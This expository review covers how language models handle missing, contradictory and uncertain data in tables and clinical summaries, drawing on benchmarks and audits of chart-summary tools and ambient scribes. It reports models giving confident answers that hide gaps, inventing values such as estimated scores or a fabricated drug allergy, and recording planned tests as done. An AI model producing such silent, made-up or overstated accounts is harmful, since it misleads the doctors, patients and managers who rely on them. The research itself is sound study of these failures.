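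In the agent's first full run, the model often stopped following the instructions on long inputs, and its pooled score with the better prompt was 71.3. The score rose to 96.1 after the agent worked in batches, checked that every item had come back in the right order, and repeated the batches that failed. These checks make the result hard to compare with the 2025 scores, but it shows that a model with a conventional design can find deletions almost perfectly in some kinds of text. In June 2026, the leaderboard on the benchmark's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had 2025 models at the top, so its scores are a poor guide to the much stronger models now in use.

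Comparing two texts is also easier than noticing a gap in one, and a model that receives the implicit string has no nine-field original to check it against. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) comes closer to this situation by asking models to review complete and incomplete lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, the models recovered them only 10–15% of the time, yet they suggested about 1.1 additions per list even when nothing was missing. A more capable model was more willing to add answers but no better at finding the missing ones. Where the correct set was unambiguous, it reported omissions about as often for complete lists as for incomplete ones.

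*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* observes that placeholders can't help a grader, because anyone who knew where to put them would already know the answer. But software that serializes a database record has the list of fields and can write a placeholder at every null, so the model never has to find the gap itself.

### From reading to writing

A model may detect a gap and still not mention it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models sometimes detect that a question lacks essential information, but continue reasoning and give a definite answer anyway. Its experiments use questions rather than summaries, but there is even less to make a model stop when it is summarizing, since nobody has asked about the missing field.

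A length limit also makes a summary more likely to leave out missing data. Disclosing the three gaps in the invented record took 19 words. A 30-word limit would leave 11 for everything else about the patient. A model would probably keep the breathlessness and the blood pressure and omit the gaps, and a doctor might well do the same.

The text that models learn from may also encourage them to leave blanks unmentioned. Early research on turning tables into prose trained models on pairs of tables and reference sentences and rewarded them for reproducing the sentence. In *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) assembled more than 120,000 such pairs from Wikipedia. Their software looked for sentences that shared a number with a table, matched at least three cells in one row, or were connected to a table by a link. Annotators then highlighted the cells that supported each sentence and deleted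 any phrase without support. The median table had 87 cells, of which the annotators highlighted three.

One sentence said that the German sprinter Gabriele Becker ran at the 1995 World Championships after winning a national under-23 title. The table of her results didn't include the title, so the annotator deleted it and kept the championships. Such editing discourages models from inventing facts to fill gaps, but it also leaves out whatever the table lacks without noting that anything is missing. A sentence such as "her time in the heats is not on record" would have had little chance of being selected, because it matches no filled cell.

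Older datasets could teach models to fill in missing facts. WikiBio paired 583,000 tables of biographical facts with text from Wikipedia articles, without removing claims the tables didn't support. If a table has no birthplace but the reference sentence gives one, a model trained on such pairs learns to supply a plausible birthplace.

Before neural networks, text-generation systems usually selected the content in one step and worded it in another. A programmer could add a rule to the first step, such as "if the allergies field is null, say so". A language model does both as it writes, so it has no separate step for such a rule, although a prompt can include the same instruction.

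The link between these collections and the behaviour of current models is inferred. Parikh and colleagues did not count how many reference sentences mention a blank. Kobayashi and colleagues write that natural language rarely marks missing values, but did not measure how rarely. Current models also learn from far more varied text, including medical writing in which "allergies not documented" is an ordinary phrase. To measure the effect of the training text, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without sentences that mention missing values and compare their summaries of the same incomplete records.

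## What models do when a table lacks the data a question needs

Even if every blank in a table reaches the model, the answer to a question may depend on how the model handles the missing values. Suppose a clinic measures patient satisfaction each month on a scale of 0 to 100, and two of its ten scores are missing.

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
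| 50 | 50 | 50 | | 50 | 50 | 50 | | 50 | 50 |

A manager asks for the average over the ten months. There are at least three ways to answer:

- Dropping the blanks gives (8 × 50) / 8 = 50.
- Counting the blanks as zeros gives (8 × 50) / 10 = 40.
- Assuming nothing about the blanks gives a range. If both missing scores were 0, the average would be 40, and if both were 100, it would be (400 + 200) / 10 = 60.

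The first method, which SQL uses by default, assumes that April and August were on average like the other months. That would be wrong if the clinic skipped its survey when it was overwhelmed. The second method gives both months the worst possible score, which makes little sense here but might be right for a column of sales, where a blank can mean that nobody bought anything. The third is always correct, but with just two scores missing, its range is 20 points wide.

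An answer that discloses the gap could read: "The average is 50 for the eight months with scores. April and August have no score, so the ten-month average could be anywhere from 40 to 60."

### A correct number is not a disclosed gap

In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can get the right answer from a faulty table. They collected 53 questions about real data, such as taxi trips and nurses' pay, and had experts clean the tables. They then added one of five kinds of fault: missing values, bad values such as 9999, outliers, inconsistent formats, or contradictions between cells. The faults affected at most 10% of rows, but a calculation that ignored them would fail or give the wrong answer.

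The researchers took the correct answer from a repaired table. If they could calculate a missing value from the rest of the table, such as body mass index from height and weight, they filled it in. Otherwise they removed the row. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers when the models could run Python code.

| Model | Clean tables | Tables with missing values |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 |
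| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.2 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.5 | 20.8 |

The prompt described all five faults and told the model to recover a flawed value if the data allowed it and otherwise discard the row. These instructions didn't solve the problem, and neither did code. Without code, o4-mini scored 83.0% on clean tables and 49.1% on tables with missing values. Code raised the first score by 17 points and the second by less than two. Gu and colleagues observed that models with code often ran a generic routine without working out what was wrong. For example, they dropped every row with a blank, which fails whenever the missing value can be recovered.

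The prompt also asked for only a final answer, and the researchers scored nothing else. Under their rules, the correct answer for the clinic is 50, because the rest of the table doesn't determine the April and August scores. A model that answered "50" would get full marks, and the manager would not learn that two months were missing.

In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. They deleted one value needed to answer each question. An LLM judge scored separately whether the answer was correct and whether it acknowledged the missing value.

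| Task | Model | Correct, complete table | Correct, value missing | Acknowledged the missing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | Llama 3.1 | 50% | 47% | 57% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 29% | 43% | 60% |
| Sum | Llama 3.1 | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 13% | 16% | 44% |
| Average | Llama 3.1 | 17% | 11% | 51% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 11% | 19% | 51% |

The two scores measure different things. On sums, Llama acknowledged the missing value in 44% of its answers but gave the expected total in only 8%, so at least 36% acknowledged the gap without giving the expected total. Qwen's lookups became more accurate when the value was missing, perhaps because the judge counted a refusal as correct.

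The acknowledgement rates are rough. The prompt included the statement that the question "has only one correct answer", which may have made the models less likely to mention a problem. Wolff and Hulsebos compared the judge with human annotators on correctness but report no such check for acknowledgement.

They also calculated the expected answers as if the missing value were 0. This doesn't change a sum, but taken literally, it makes the clinic's average 40. The same table would therefore have a correct answer of 50 in one study and 40 in the other, and a model that gave either number without explanation would be right in only one of them.

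### Finding the fault and knowing what to do about it

Newer models still struggle with these tables. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested five models with code on 313 of RADAR's table-question pairs, including the clean ones. GPT-5 Mini got 56.9% right and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 59.7%.

To find out why, the researchers had people locate the faults in 154 of the tables and decide how to fix them. They gave three models each table in its original form, with every relevant fault marked, and with the repairs already made. The notice with the marked version said that the errors were verified, and told the model to correct each one if the table supported a reliable replacement and otherwise to exclude the row. These are the percentages of correct answers with code:

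| Model | Original | Faults marked | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

Marking the faults raised scores by 8 to 11 points, which could be chance, and repairing them added another 39 to 59. The models could do the arithmetic, and much of their trouble was deciding what to do with a fault after someone had pointed it out. The 154 tables include all five kinds of fault, so the figures for missing values alone may differ. A placeholder such as "not measured" also marks a fault, so these results suggest that it won't be enough when the model has to calculate something, though it may be enough for a summary that only has to mention the blank.

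Models can also fail to find the blanks. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues blanked three cells that a question depended on and asked two smaller models to identify the affected rows. Unlike in AbsenceBench, the models had no complete copy to compare against. Qwen-Turbo found all three rows in 80.5% of tables when the rows were close together and in 48.0% when they were far apart. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 64.2% and 35.0%.

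### Questions that no longer have an answer

Every question in the tests so far had a correct answer. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the data no longer support an answer. They took answerable questions about spreadsheets and other data files from two existing benchmarks, AIDABench-QA and DABench, and used language models to edit the files in seven ways. Ten experts then voted on whether each result was valid, and the researchers kept only those with at least 90% of votes in favor, which left 1,205 unanswerable cases.

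| Change | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a necessary column, or ask about one that doesn't exist | 396 | Staff evaluations lose their total score |
| Blank out necessary values | 282 | One supplier has no transaction amount |
| Give two different columns the same header | 208 | "Years since joining" becomes a second "Your age" |
| Add a value that contradicts another | 148 | A product has two launch quantities |
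| Remove data needed only at a later step | 121 | Car sales remain, but the battery makers are gone |
| Remove a whole file | 32 | One of two lists to compare is missing |
| Remove the structure that gives values their meaning | 18 | Ten monthly sheets become one, with no month column |

Eight models worked on the files with code tools. An LLM judge gave each answer a score r:

- r = 1 for a *full refusal*, which declines to answer or asks for clarification, gives the right reason and contains no concrete result.
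- r = 0.5 for a *partial refusal*, which recognizes the problem but still gives a vague, speculative or substitute answer.
- r = 0 for *no refusal*, which includes refusals for the wrong reason and unusable responses.

A model's score on each benchmark is the mean of r. The table averages the results for the two, in percent.

| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
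| GPT-5.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 68.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.5 | 6.9 | 81.7 | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 81.7 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 7.9 | 83.9 | 12.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 86.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.2 | 2.6 | 91.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | 4.7 | 90.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.7 | 4.6 | 91.6 | 6.0 |

Even GPT-5.5 gave no valid refusal in about two thirds of cases. Shi and colleagues found that 74.8% of the AIDABench-QA responses that did not refuse were silent, meaning the model gave an unsupported answer with no sign of a problem. In the rest, the model noticed the problem but went ahead anyway, ran out of steps, or returned nothing usable.

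Newer models may do better, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' flight-cancellation test when the search reported a second match.

### When two values contradict each other

The models detected missing data far more often than contradictions. Together, the eight models scored 16.49% on the five changes that delete information and 0.46% on the two that create a conflict. The second score covers 2,848 answers and is equivalent to about 13 full refusals.

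In one published case, Claude Sonnet 5 is asked how many range hoods (kitchen extractor fans) a company launched in total.

1. The original ledger has 40 rows and a total of 1,151 hoods. One row gives a launch quantity of 43 for a product called A-Model-1.
2. The researchers add a row with the same product, barcode range and other details, but a quantity of 25.
3. If 43 is right, the total is still 1,151. If 25 is right, it is 1,133. Nothing in the file shows which.
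4. Claude reads the ledger, which now has 41 rows, and adds up the whole column.
5. It answers that the total is 1,176, without mentioning the two rows.

The answer is wrong whichever row is right, because it counts the same launch twice. A deleted column would probably have caused an error in the code, but here every cell held a valid number, so the sum ran normally. A human reader can see a blank in a table, but a contradiction leaves no empty cell, so the reader has to compare two rows that may be far apart.

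A model can detect a conflict in the data and still handle it badly. In a staff evaluation file with two columns headed "Total Score", GPT-5.5 compared the columns and found that they differed in 399 rows. Its software had automatically labelled the second one "Total Score.1", and the model used the first because its name matched the question exactly. It reported that 58.48% of staff were high performers, whereas the second column would have given 69.79%.

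Models can also report missing data as a zero. Qwen3.6 27B was asked to count the people who appeared in both of two lists. It detected that one of the files was missing but still answered "0", without the data to support that count. The original files had 30 people in common.

### Does a labelled estimate deserve only half credit?

The most helpful answer to the clinic's question would lose half its marks under Shi and colleagues' rules. The table shows how five possible answers would score under each of the three studies' rules, though a judge might score some of the answers differently.

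| Answer | Gu and colleagues | Wolff and Hulsebos | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50" | Correct | Incorrect, gap not acknowledged | 0 |
| "40" | Incorrect | Correct, gap not acknowledged | 0 |
| "50 for the eight months with scores; April and August are missing" | Correct, if the final answer is just "50" | Incorrect, gap acknowledged | 0.5 |
| "Between 40 and 60, because April and August are missing" | Incorrect | Incorrect, gap acknowledged | 0.5 |
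| "I can't calculate this, because April and August are missing" | Incorrect | Incorrect, gap acknowledged | 1 |

The third answer gives the manager all the information in the refusal, plus a figure that may be good enough. A similar answer would have suited one of the study's own cases. A user asks for the average transaction amount "for records with transaction data", and one of 21 suppliers has a blank amount. Gemini 3 Pro averaged the other 20 and answered $311,100. This was 4.5% too high, since restoring the deleted amount of about $30,000 would bring the average to roughly $297,700. Leaving out the supplier was arguably what the user had asked for, but Gemini should have mentioned it. If it had written "$311,100 across the 20 suppliers with an amount on file", the scoring rules would have given it half credit, the same as a guess with a vague caveat.

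But estimates can also be far worse. When the total score was missing from the staff evaluation file, Gemini 3 Pro invented one by averaging four other scores, and reported that 16% of staff were high performers. The true share was at least 58%. Labeling the result "estimated from the four other scores" would have been honest, but a manager might have used the figure anyway. No reasonable estimate was possible for the missing list of people.

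A labelled estimate is most useful when it describes the data that exist, such as the average of eight months, and riskier when the model has to supply the missing part. Most hospital and company records are private, and *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) reports that language models are worse at filling in missing values in private or specialized data than in public datasets. It suggests that information from the internet helps them with public datasets.

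The dispute over half credit doesn't change the overall result much. If every partial refusal earned full marks, GPT-5.5's score would rise from 24.2% to 31.9%.

### What warnings and automatic checks change

Shi and colleagues report that warning models about such problems in the prompt raised their scores significantly, especially for stronger models, but reliability stayed low. They don't give figures.

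Zhang and colleagues tested more detailed instructions. For a missing value, the model had to check whether the rest of the table determined it, fill it in only if exactly one value was possible, and drop the row only if the question needed the value and it couldn't be recovered. Qwen Plus already had a list of suspected faults, and when the detailed instructions replaced general ones, its correct answers rose from 25 to 30 out of 53 on tables with missing values and stayed at 49 out of 53 on clean tables. The gain is too small to be sure of, but the model didn't start changing data that had nothing wrong with them.

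Instructions can't help much if the model has no way to discover the problem. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied agents that query online services, some of which return an empty result when they don't recognize a search term. In 94 of 192 runs, the agent ended up with no rows. It tried another term in 11 of these and never found the data. When searching for information security, models tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the service's term was "it". Most of the final answers were suitably cautious, but in 28% the agent stated flatly that there was nothing to find, and in 12% it made up a figure.

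Software can catch some of these errors before the model answers. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 data-analysis runs that had scored zero, all by an agent that checks its own work. In 405 of them, the agent returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. The errors included wrong calculations, faulty transformations, badly chosen data and made-up data. One run silently lost a year of data when it joined two tables.

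Their own system records what each step reads and produces, and checks new steps against those records. For example, if a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", the software rejects a search for "United States" and shows the model the actual values. It does this only if it has a complete list of the column's values. On the same 1,054 tasks and with the same underlying model, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. The most common remaining silent error, using the wrong data or the wrong part of it, fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% of delivered answers.

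## What clinical summaries leave out and what they state too firmly

Checks like these work well for columns with definite values, but about 80% of the data in health records is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. Software can't list the blanks in a ward-round note as it can in a table, so most evaluations of clinical summaries rely on a person or another language model to compare the summary with its source.

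Evaluators can compare a summary with the patient's chart to find omissions, where the summary leaves out a fact in the chart, or disclosed gaps, where the summary notes that a fact is missing from the chart. Nearly all published evaluations measure omissions. A few also report filled gaps, where the summary supplies a fact that the chart lacks, but none of the main evaluations counts disclosed gaps.

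### How software produces the summaries

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of Epic's chart-summary tool. The doctor picked notes from a list in the patient's record, and GPT-4 summarized them using a fixed prompt.

A *discharge summary* tells the patient's next doctors what happened in hospital. It usually covers diagnoses, medicines, allergies, test results and follow-up. A single clinician often has to compile it from admission notes, ward rounds, operation notes and laboratory reports, which is why hospitals want to automate it.

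Software called an *ambient scribe* transcribes a consultation, and a language model drafts a *visit note*, the record of that consultation, for the clinician to check and sign. The draft is therefore based on what people said aloud. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) examined drafts from 3,000 US primary-care visits and had a language model classify why facts were missing. About 33% of the missing facts depended on context from the patient's chart, and the drafting model had simply left out another 15%. Nearly half needed information that a short question to the clinician could have supplied, such as an examination finding nobody had said aloud.

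### Why "not recorded" and "no known allergies" lead to different treatment

Suppose the invented heart patient develops a chest infection, and a doctor considers amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The words "allergies not recorded" in the summary would give the doctor a reason to ask the patient or call the family doctor first. If the summary has "no known allergies" instead, the doctor can reasonably assume someone has already asked and prescribe the drug, which could be fatal for a patient who once had a severe reaction to penicillin.

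*Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* describes two harms from poor allergy records. Patients may receive a drug again if their allergy to it is undocumented, and a vague label such as "allergic to antibiotics" may keep them from getting the best treatment.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, gives an example of a filled gap. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack. The audit also found an omission in another consultation, where the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note recorded a prescription without any allergy status.

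Most mature health-record systems can warn doctors when they prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to. But *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* explains that allergy information may also be in notes and laboratory results that don't connect to the allergy list. If the list is blank, the system has nothing to check the prescription against, so it won't necessarily catch an unsupported statement in the summary that the patient has no allergies.

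Allergy fields that are filled in can also be incomplete. According to the same paper, 30–50% of allergy labels lack information doctors need to judge the risk. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, which compared primary-care and hospital systems, reports that the reaction's severity was unknown in more than 90% of cases.

### What the main evaluations counted

Kahl and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego on summaries of real charts. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues had emergency doctors compare summaries of 100 visits with the original notes.

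In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven primary-care doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records. GPT-4 and a doctor each summarized every record, and three other doctors rated both summaries without being told who wrote them. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and clinician summaries for 401 newborns in intensive care, using a list of 72 fields.

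| Study | Facts the chart contained | Facts the chart lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | 46 comments about missing information | Not counted |
| Williams and colleagues | Omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries | 15 cases of filled-in redactions; disclosed gaps not counted |
| Shemtob and colleagues | Doctors rated whether important information was missing | One filled gap, found in a rater's comment |
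| Singh and colleagues | 1,010 omissions by the AI, 2,703 by clinicians | Fields without evidence in the chart not scored |

Standard rating forms also have no item for whether a note discloses missing information. Physicians use the form in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* to assess notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. A note would get no credit for stating that nobody asked about smoking.

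### Facts that the summaries dropped

The physicians in Kahl and colleagues' study liked the tool on the whole. They made 71 positive comments, compared with 46 about missing information, 20 about confusing information and five about hallucinations or errors. One summary didn't mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although one of the summarized notes did.

Another 27 comments concerned technical limits. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined, and one physician complained that this restricted a summary to two notes. A reader who doesn't know about the limit could mistake a summary of two notes for a summary of the whole chart.

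These comments are a poor guide to how often omissions occur. The physicians chose what to write about, and they could report a missing fact only if they noticed its absence. The model was the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and newer models can read far more text at once.

Williams and colleagues' reviewers looked for errors systematically. The table shows the percentage of summaries with each type.

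| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Information that contradicts the note | 36 | 10 |
| Information with no basis in the note | 64 | 42 |
| Relevant information left out | 50 | 47 |
| No errors | 10 | 33 |

GPT-4 contradicted the note much less often than the older model, but it left out relevant information almost as often. The most common omissions were physical findings, such as a cut or a heart murmur. One summary didn't mention a concern about a Tylenol overdose. The reviewers agreed less often about omissions than about the other errors, since doctors differ on what a summary should include.

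Error rates also depend on the unit. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), which has an author from a scribe company, reports two widely cited rates, hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. These are much lower than 42% and 47%, but they are rates per sentence, and a note has many sentences. If errors were independent, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance (1 − 0.9853³⁰) of containing at least one hallucination.

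The reviewer's standard can matter even more. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three scribes and had a language model propose errors in the 565 resulting notes. Two models then tried to refute the more important candidates, and a third settled disagreements. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one of these. But when the researchers rechecked a sample, a reviewing model accepted 9.3% of candidates under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

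Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that survived, compared with 54–86% in four earlier audits with human reviewers. These percentages alone are therefore not enough to conclude that one product omits more than another.

### Blanks that the summaries filled

Williams and colleagues' study accidentally tested whether GPT-4 fills gaps in clinical notes. The hospital had used software to remove identifying details from the notes, and the software sometimes removed medical details too. GPT-4 was told to add nothing that wasn't in the note, but filled-in redactions were still the most common type of hallucination, making up 15 of the 48 that the reviewers classified. In one, GPT-4 replaced a redacted passage with "headache".

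Much of the rest was follow-up advice, which discharge summaries normally include. When the note had none, GPT-4 added its own, including appointments with specialists that nobody had arranged. The advice was often medically sensible, which would make the additions harder for a reader to spot. The study doesn't report how many redactions GPT-4 left alone, so the 15 cases can't be converted into a rate.

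Shemtob and colleagues found a subtler case, in which GPT-4 attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medicine to "worsening control". The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and the repeat blood test of diabetes control hadn't been done yet. The summary didn't show that the test was missing and supplied a plausible result for it.

*Automated generation of discharge summaries* (Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues, 2025) is the study that comes closest to turning a table into prose. The researchers used a Llama 3 model to write German discharge summaries for 25 pancreatic surgery patients from structured fields. The data had no field for the date of the patient's first visit to the clinic. In half the summaries, the model gave the date of first diagnosis instead, although the two dates were the same for only two patients. When the researchers supplied the correct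 date, the model used it.

They had also tried telling the model to write "MISSING" where it lacked information, and recorded no improvement. This is weak evidence against placeholders, because they tested the instruction on one patient and judged the result by its readability and its similarity to a doctor's letter. A letter that discloses its gaps could easily score worse on both.

Their data preparation also created some ambiguity because it included smoking status only for current or former smokers and laboratory results only when they were abnormal. The model's input on smoking would therefore be the same for a patient who had never smoked and one whom nobody had asked.

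Scribes fill gaps in conversations in a similar way. When a patient's name was inaudible or nobody had mentioned the patient's sex, the products in Fox and colleagues' audit often supplied one. One note named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. A scribe with access to the patient's record would avoid many of these errors, but the researchers gave the products only the consultation. They also didn't count how often a product flagged a gap instead of filling it.

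In a survey of staff who tried a scribe in outpatient clinics, 47% reported hallucinations, according to *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*. These included drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status that nobody had discussed.

A medical phrase can also suggest that a question was asked when it wasn't. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* describes a clinician who asked whether a patient could hear voices. The scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations", which the clinician considered a good translation. If the clinician hadn't asked, the same words would have recorded a "no" that the patient hadn't given.

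Singh and colleagues tested one of the few systems that discloses gaps by design. If a section was blank after the first attempt, the software searched related parts of the chart. It found 2,799 missing sections across the 401 babies and filled 1,087 of them. Where a section was still missing, the final summary was to include the words "Not documented during admission". (*EHRSummarizer* (2026), another system, instructs its model to state which areas are unavailable or uncertain.)

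Nobody scored those words. Each quality measure covered only about a tenth of the possible fields, because many fields didn't apply to a given baby or had too little evidence in the chart. The wording also doesn't distinguish a test staff forgot to record from one the baby didn't need.

### When "possible" becomes definite

A structured record can use a verificationStatus code to mark heart failure as provisional. A doctor's note may convey this only through a single word, such as "possible", which a model can drop without making the sentence ungrammatical or noticeably less fluent.

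Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,200 full or partial discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. Software extracted 9,184 findings, each paired with the words that show how certain it is, such as "pneumonia" with "cannot exclude". Three models summarized each document for another clinician and, separately, rewrote it for the patient. A guarded prompt told them to preserve uncertain statements and add no diagnoses. The table shows the results for the clinicians' summaries, in percent.

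| Model | Prompt | Findings kept | Of those, same certainty | Of those, stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | 55.3 | 43.3 | 41.9 |
| | Guarded | 67.8 | 62.5 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 50.0 | 45.6 | 38.1 |
| | Guarded | 62.5 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Plain | 53.4 | 44.4 | 37.9 |
| | Guarded | 59.2 | 56.2 | 29.3 |

With the plain prompt, Gemini kept half the findings and preserved the certainty of 45.6% of those, so only about 23% of all findings appeared in the summaries with their original certainty. The guarded prompt raised this to 39%. Some omissions are legitimate, since a short summary can't include everything, but it should still make clear how certain each included finding is.

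The models often removed the uncertainty from a finding completely, but they made a finding sound less certain than the original in about 2% of cases or fewer. The versions for patients were worse. With the plain prompt, they kept the original level of certainty for only 34–39% of the findings they included. Patients are also less able than doctors to check a diagnosis against the evidence.

Misunderstanding the words explains only part of the models' difficulty. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini single findings and asked it to rate how certain each was on a five-level scale, it chose the right level 78.4% of the time. They suggest that models prioritize brevity and fluency when they summarize, and that hedges may often have been dropped from their training text too.

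The exact rates are less certain than the direction of the finding. About 35% of the pairs were plain negatives such as "no pneumonia", so the table doesn't cover only provisional diagnoses. Reviewers checked 891 pairs and judged the software's extraction correct in 82% of them.

Summaries can also present plans as completed actions. Fox and colleagues' audit includes 32 findings in which a scribe recorded a planned investigation as already done. In one consultation, reception still had to arrange a heart tracing, but the scribe recorded that the clinic had performed it that day. A doctor who read the note might look for the result but would have no reason to book the test. In another case, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the scribe listed both as prescribed.

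### Summaries of summaries

A lost hedge is hard to recover. Suppose a doctor writes "possible heart failure" and a model shortens it to "heart failure". If the next model reads only that summary, it has no reason to put "possible" back, and each further summary is another chance to lose any hedges that remain. If a summary that keeps the diagnosis has a probability p of stating it as definite, the chance that this has happened after n rounds is

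1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 10%, the chance after five rounds is 41%. If p is 25%, close to the guarded rates for Claude and Gemini, the chance after three rounds is 58%. These figures assume that p stays the same and that each model receives only the previous summary. In practice, the original note usually stays in the chart, where a later model or doctor may read it.

In a preliminary study, *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) examined *diagnostic overcall*, where AI documents a possible diagnosis that a clinician would have left out. For example, a doctor may mention a cancer's return, calling it "unlikely", only because the patient keeps asking about it, and a model may treat it as a real possibility.

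The experiment used intensive-care records from before language models were in use:

1. A model reworded a passage from a patient's notes.
2. It then made a second version with an added diagnosis that was absent from the record, worded as an unconfirmed possibility.
3. Another model read the whole record with each version and wrote the hospital-course section of a discharge summary.
4. An LLM judge checked whether the added diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the altered record.

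The main model, Gemma-4-26B, included the diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of pairs when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The difference was not statistically significant. For five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% in the first case and from 2.5% to 23.9% in the second.

The models in Liu and colleagues' study almost always kept the uncertainty, and none stated the added diagnosis as confirmed in more than 0.6% of pairs. That is far below the rates in Du and colleagues' study, even though both studies tested prompts that told the models to preserve hedges. Liu and colleagues used different models and followed one clearly worded possibility per record, while Du and colleagues matched thousands of phrases automatically, including plain negatives. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

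An unfounded diagnosis can do harm even when it is labeled "possible". Once it is in both a note and a summary, a reader may think two sources support it. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be overcalls, meaning the record didn't support them. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The researchers had chosen half the pairs from cases where the diagnosis carried over, so seven out of 14 isn't an estimate of how often this happens. Standard quality scores barely changed when an overcall was present.

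Liu and colleagues also studied *note bloat*, the build-up of repetitive text in a record. They inserted AI summaries of earlier notes until these made up 5% to 50% of the record, then compared the results with records padded to the same length with copied human text or boilerplate. At 50%, an LLM judge rated the accuracy of the main model's summaries 0.47 points lower, on a 1-to-5 scale, than when the padding was copied human text. This difference is small, about half the variation between repeated runs of the same summary, but a measure of textual similarity fell for all seven models they tested.

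The decline in later summaries came from the content of the AI summaries, not from AI wording alone. With AI summaries in the record, later summaries became longer and included more claims that were absent from the clinicians' own version. When a model reworded copied human notes without summarizing them, later summaries were about as good as with the original wording.

The study didn't repeat the process over several rounds and lists this as future work. Provisional diagnoses could plausibly become settled gradually through repeated summarization, but this experiment didn't test that directly.

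### Clinicians also leave things out

In Singh and colleagues' study, clinicians' summaries had more than twice as many omissions as the AI summaries. The table shows the five sections with the most errors.

| Section | Omissions by AI | Omissions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 119 | 1,032 |
| Medicines | 409 | 489 |
| Test results | 332 | 350 |
| Procedures | 20 | 342 |
| Jaundice | 32 | 107 |
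| All sections | 1,010 | 2,703 |

Vital signs account for 54% of the difference, and the system inserted their ranges using ordinary rules, not the language model. The difference was much smaller for medicines and test results. A clinician may also have left out a normal blood pressure on purpose.

The comparison favoured the AI in other ways. GPT-4o mini both wrote and graded the AI summaries. The researchers revised its prompts 15 times in response to omissions, while the clinicians wrote under normal working conditions. In the discussion, the researchers write that the AI scored lower than the clinicians for avoiding invention, which they attribute to guesses from sparse notes, but the paper's tables show the AI scoring higher.

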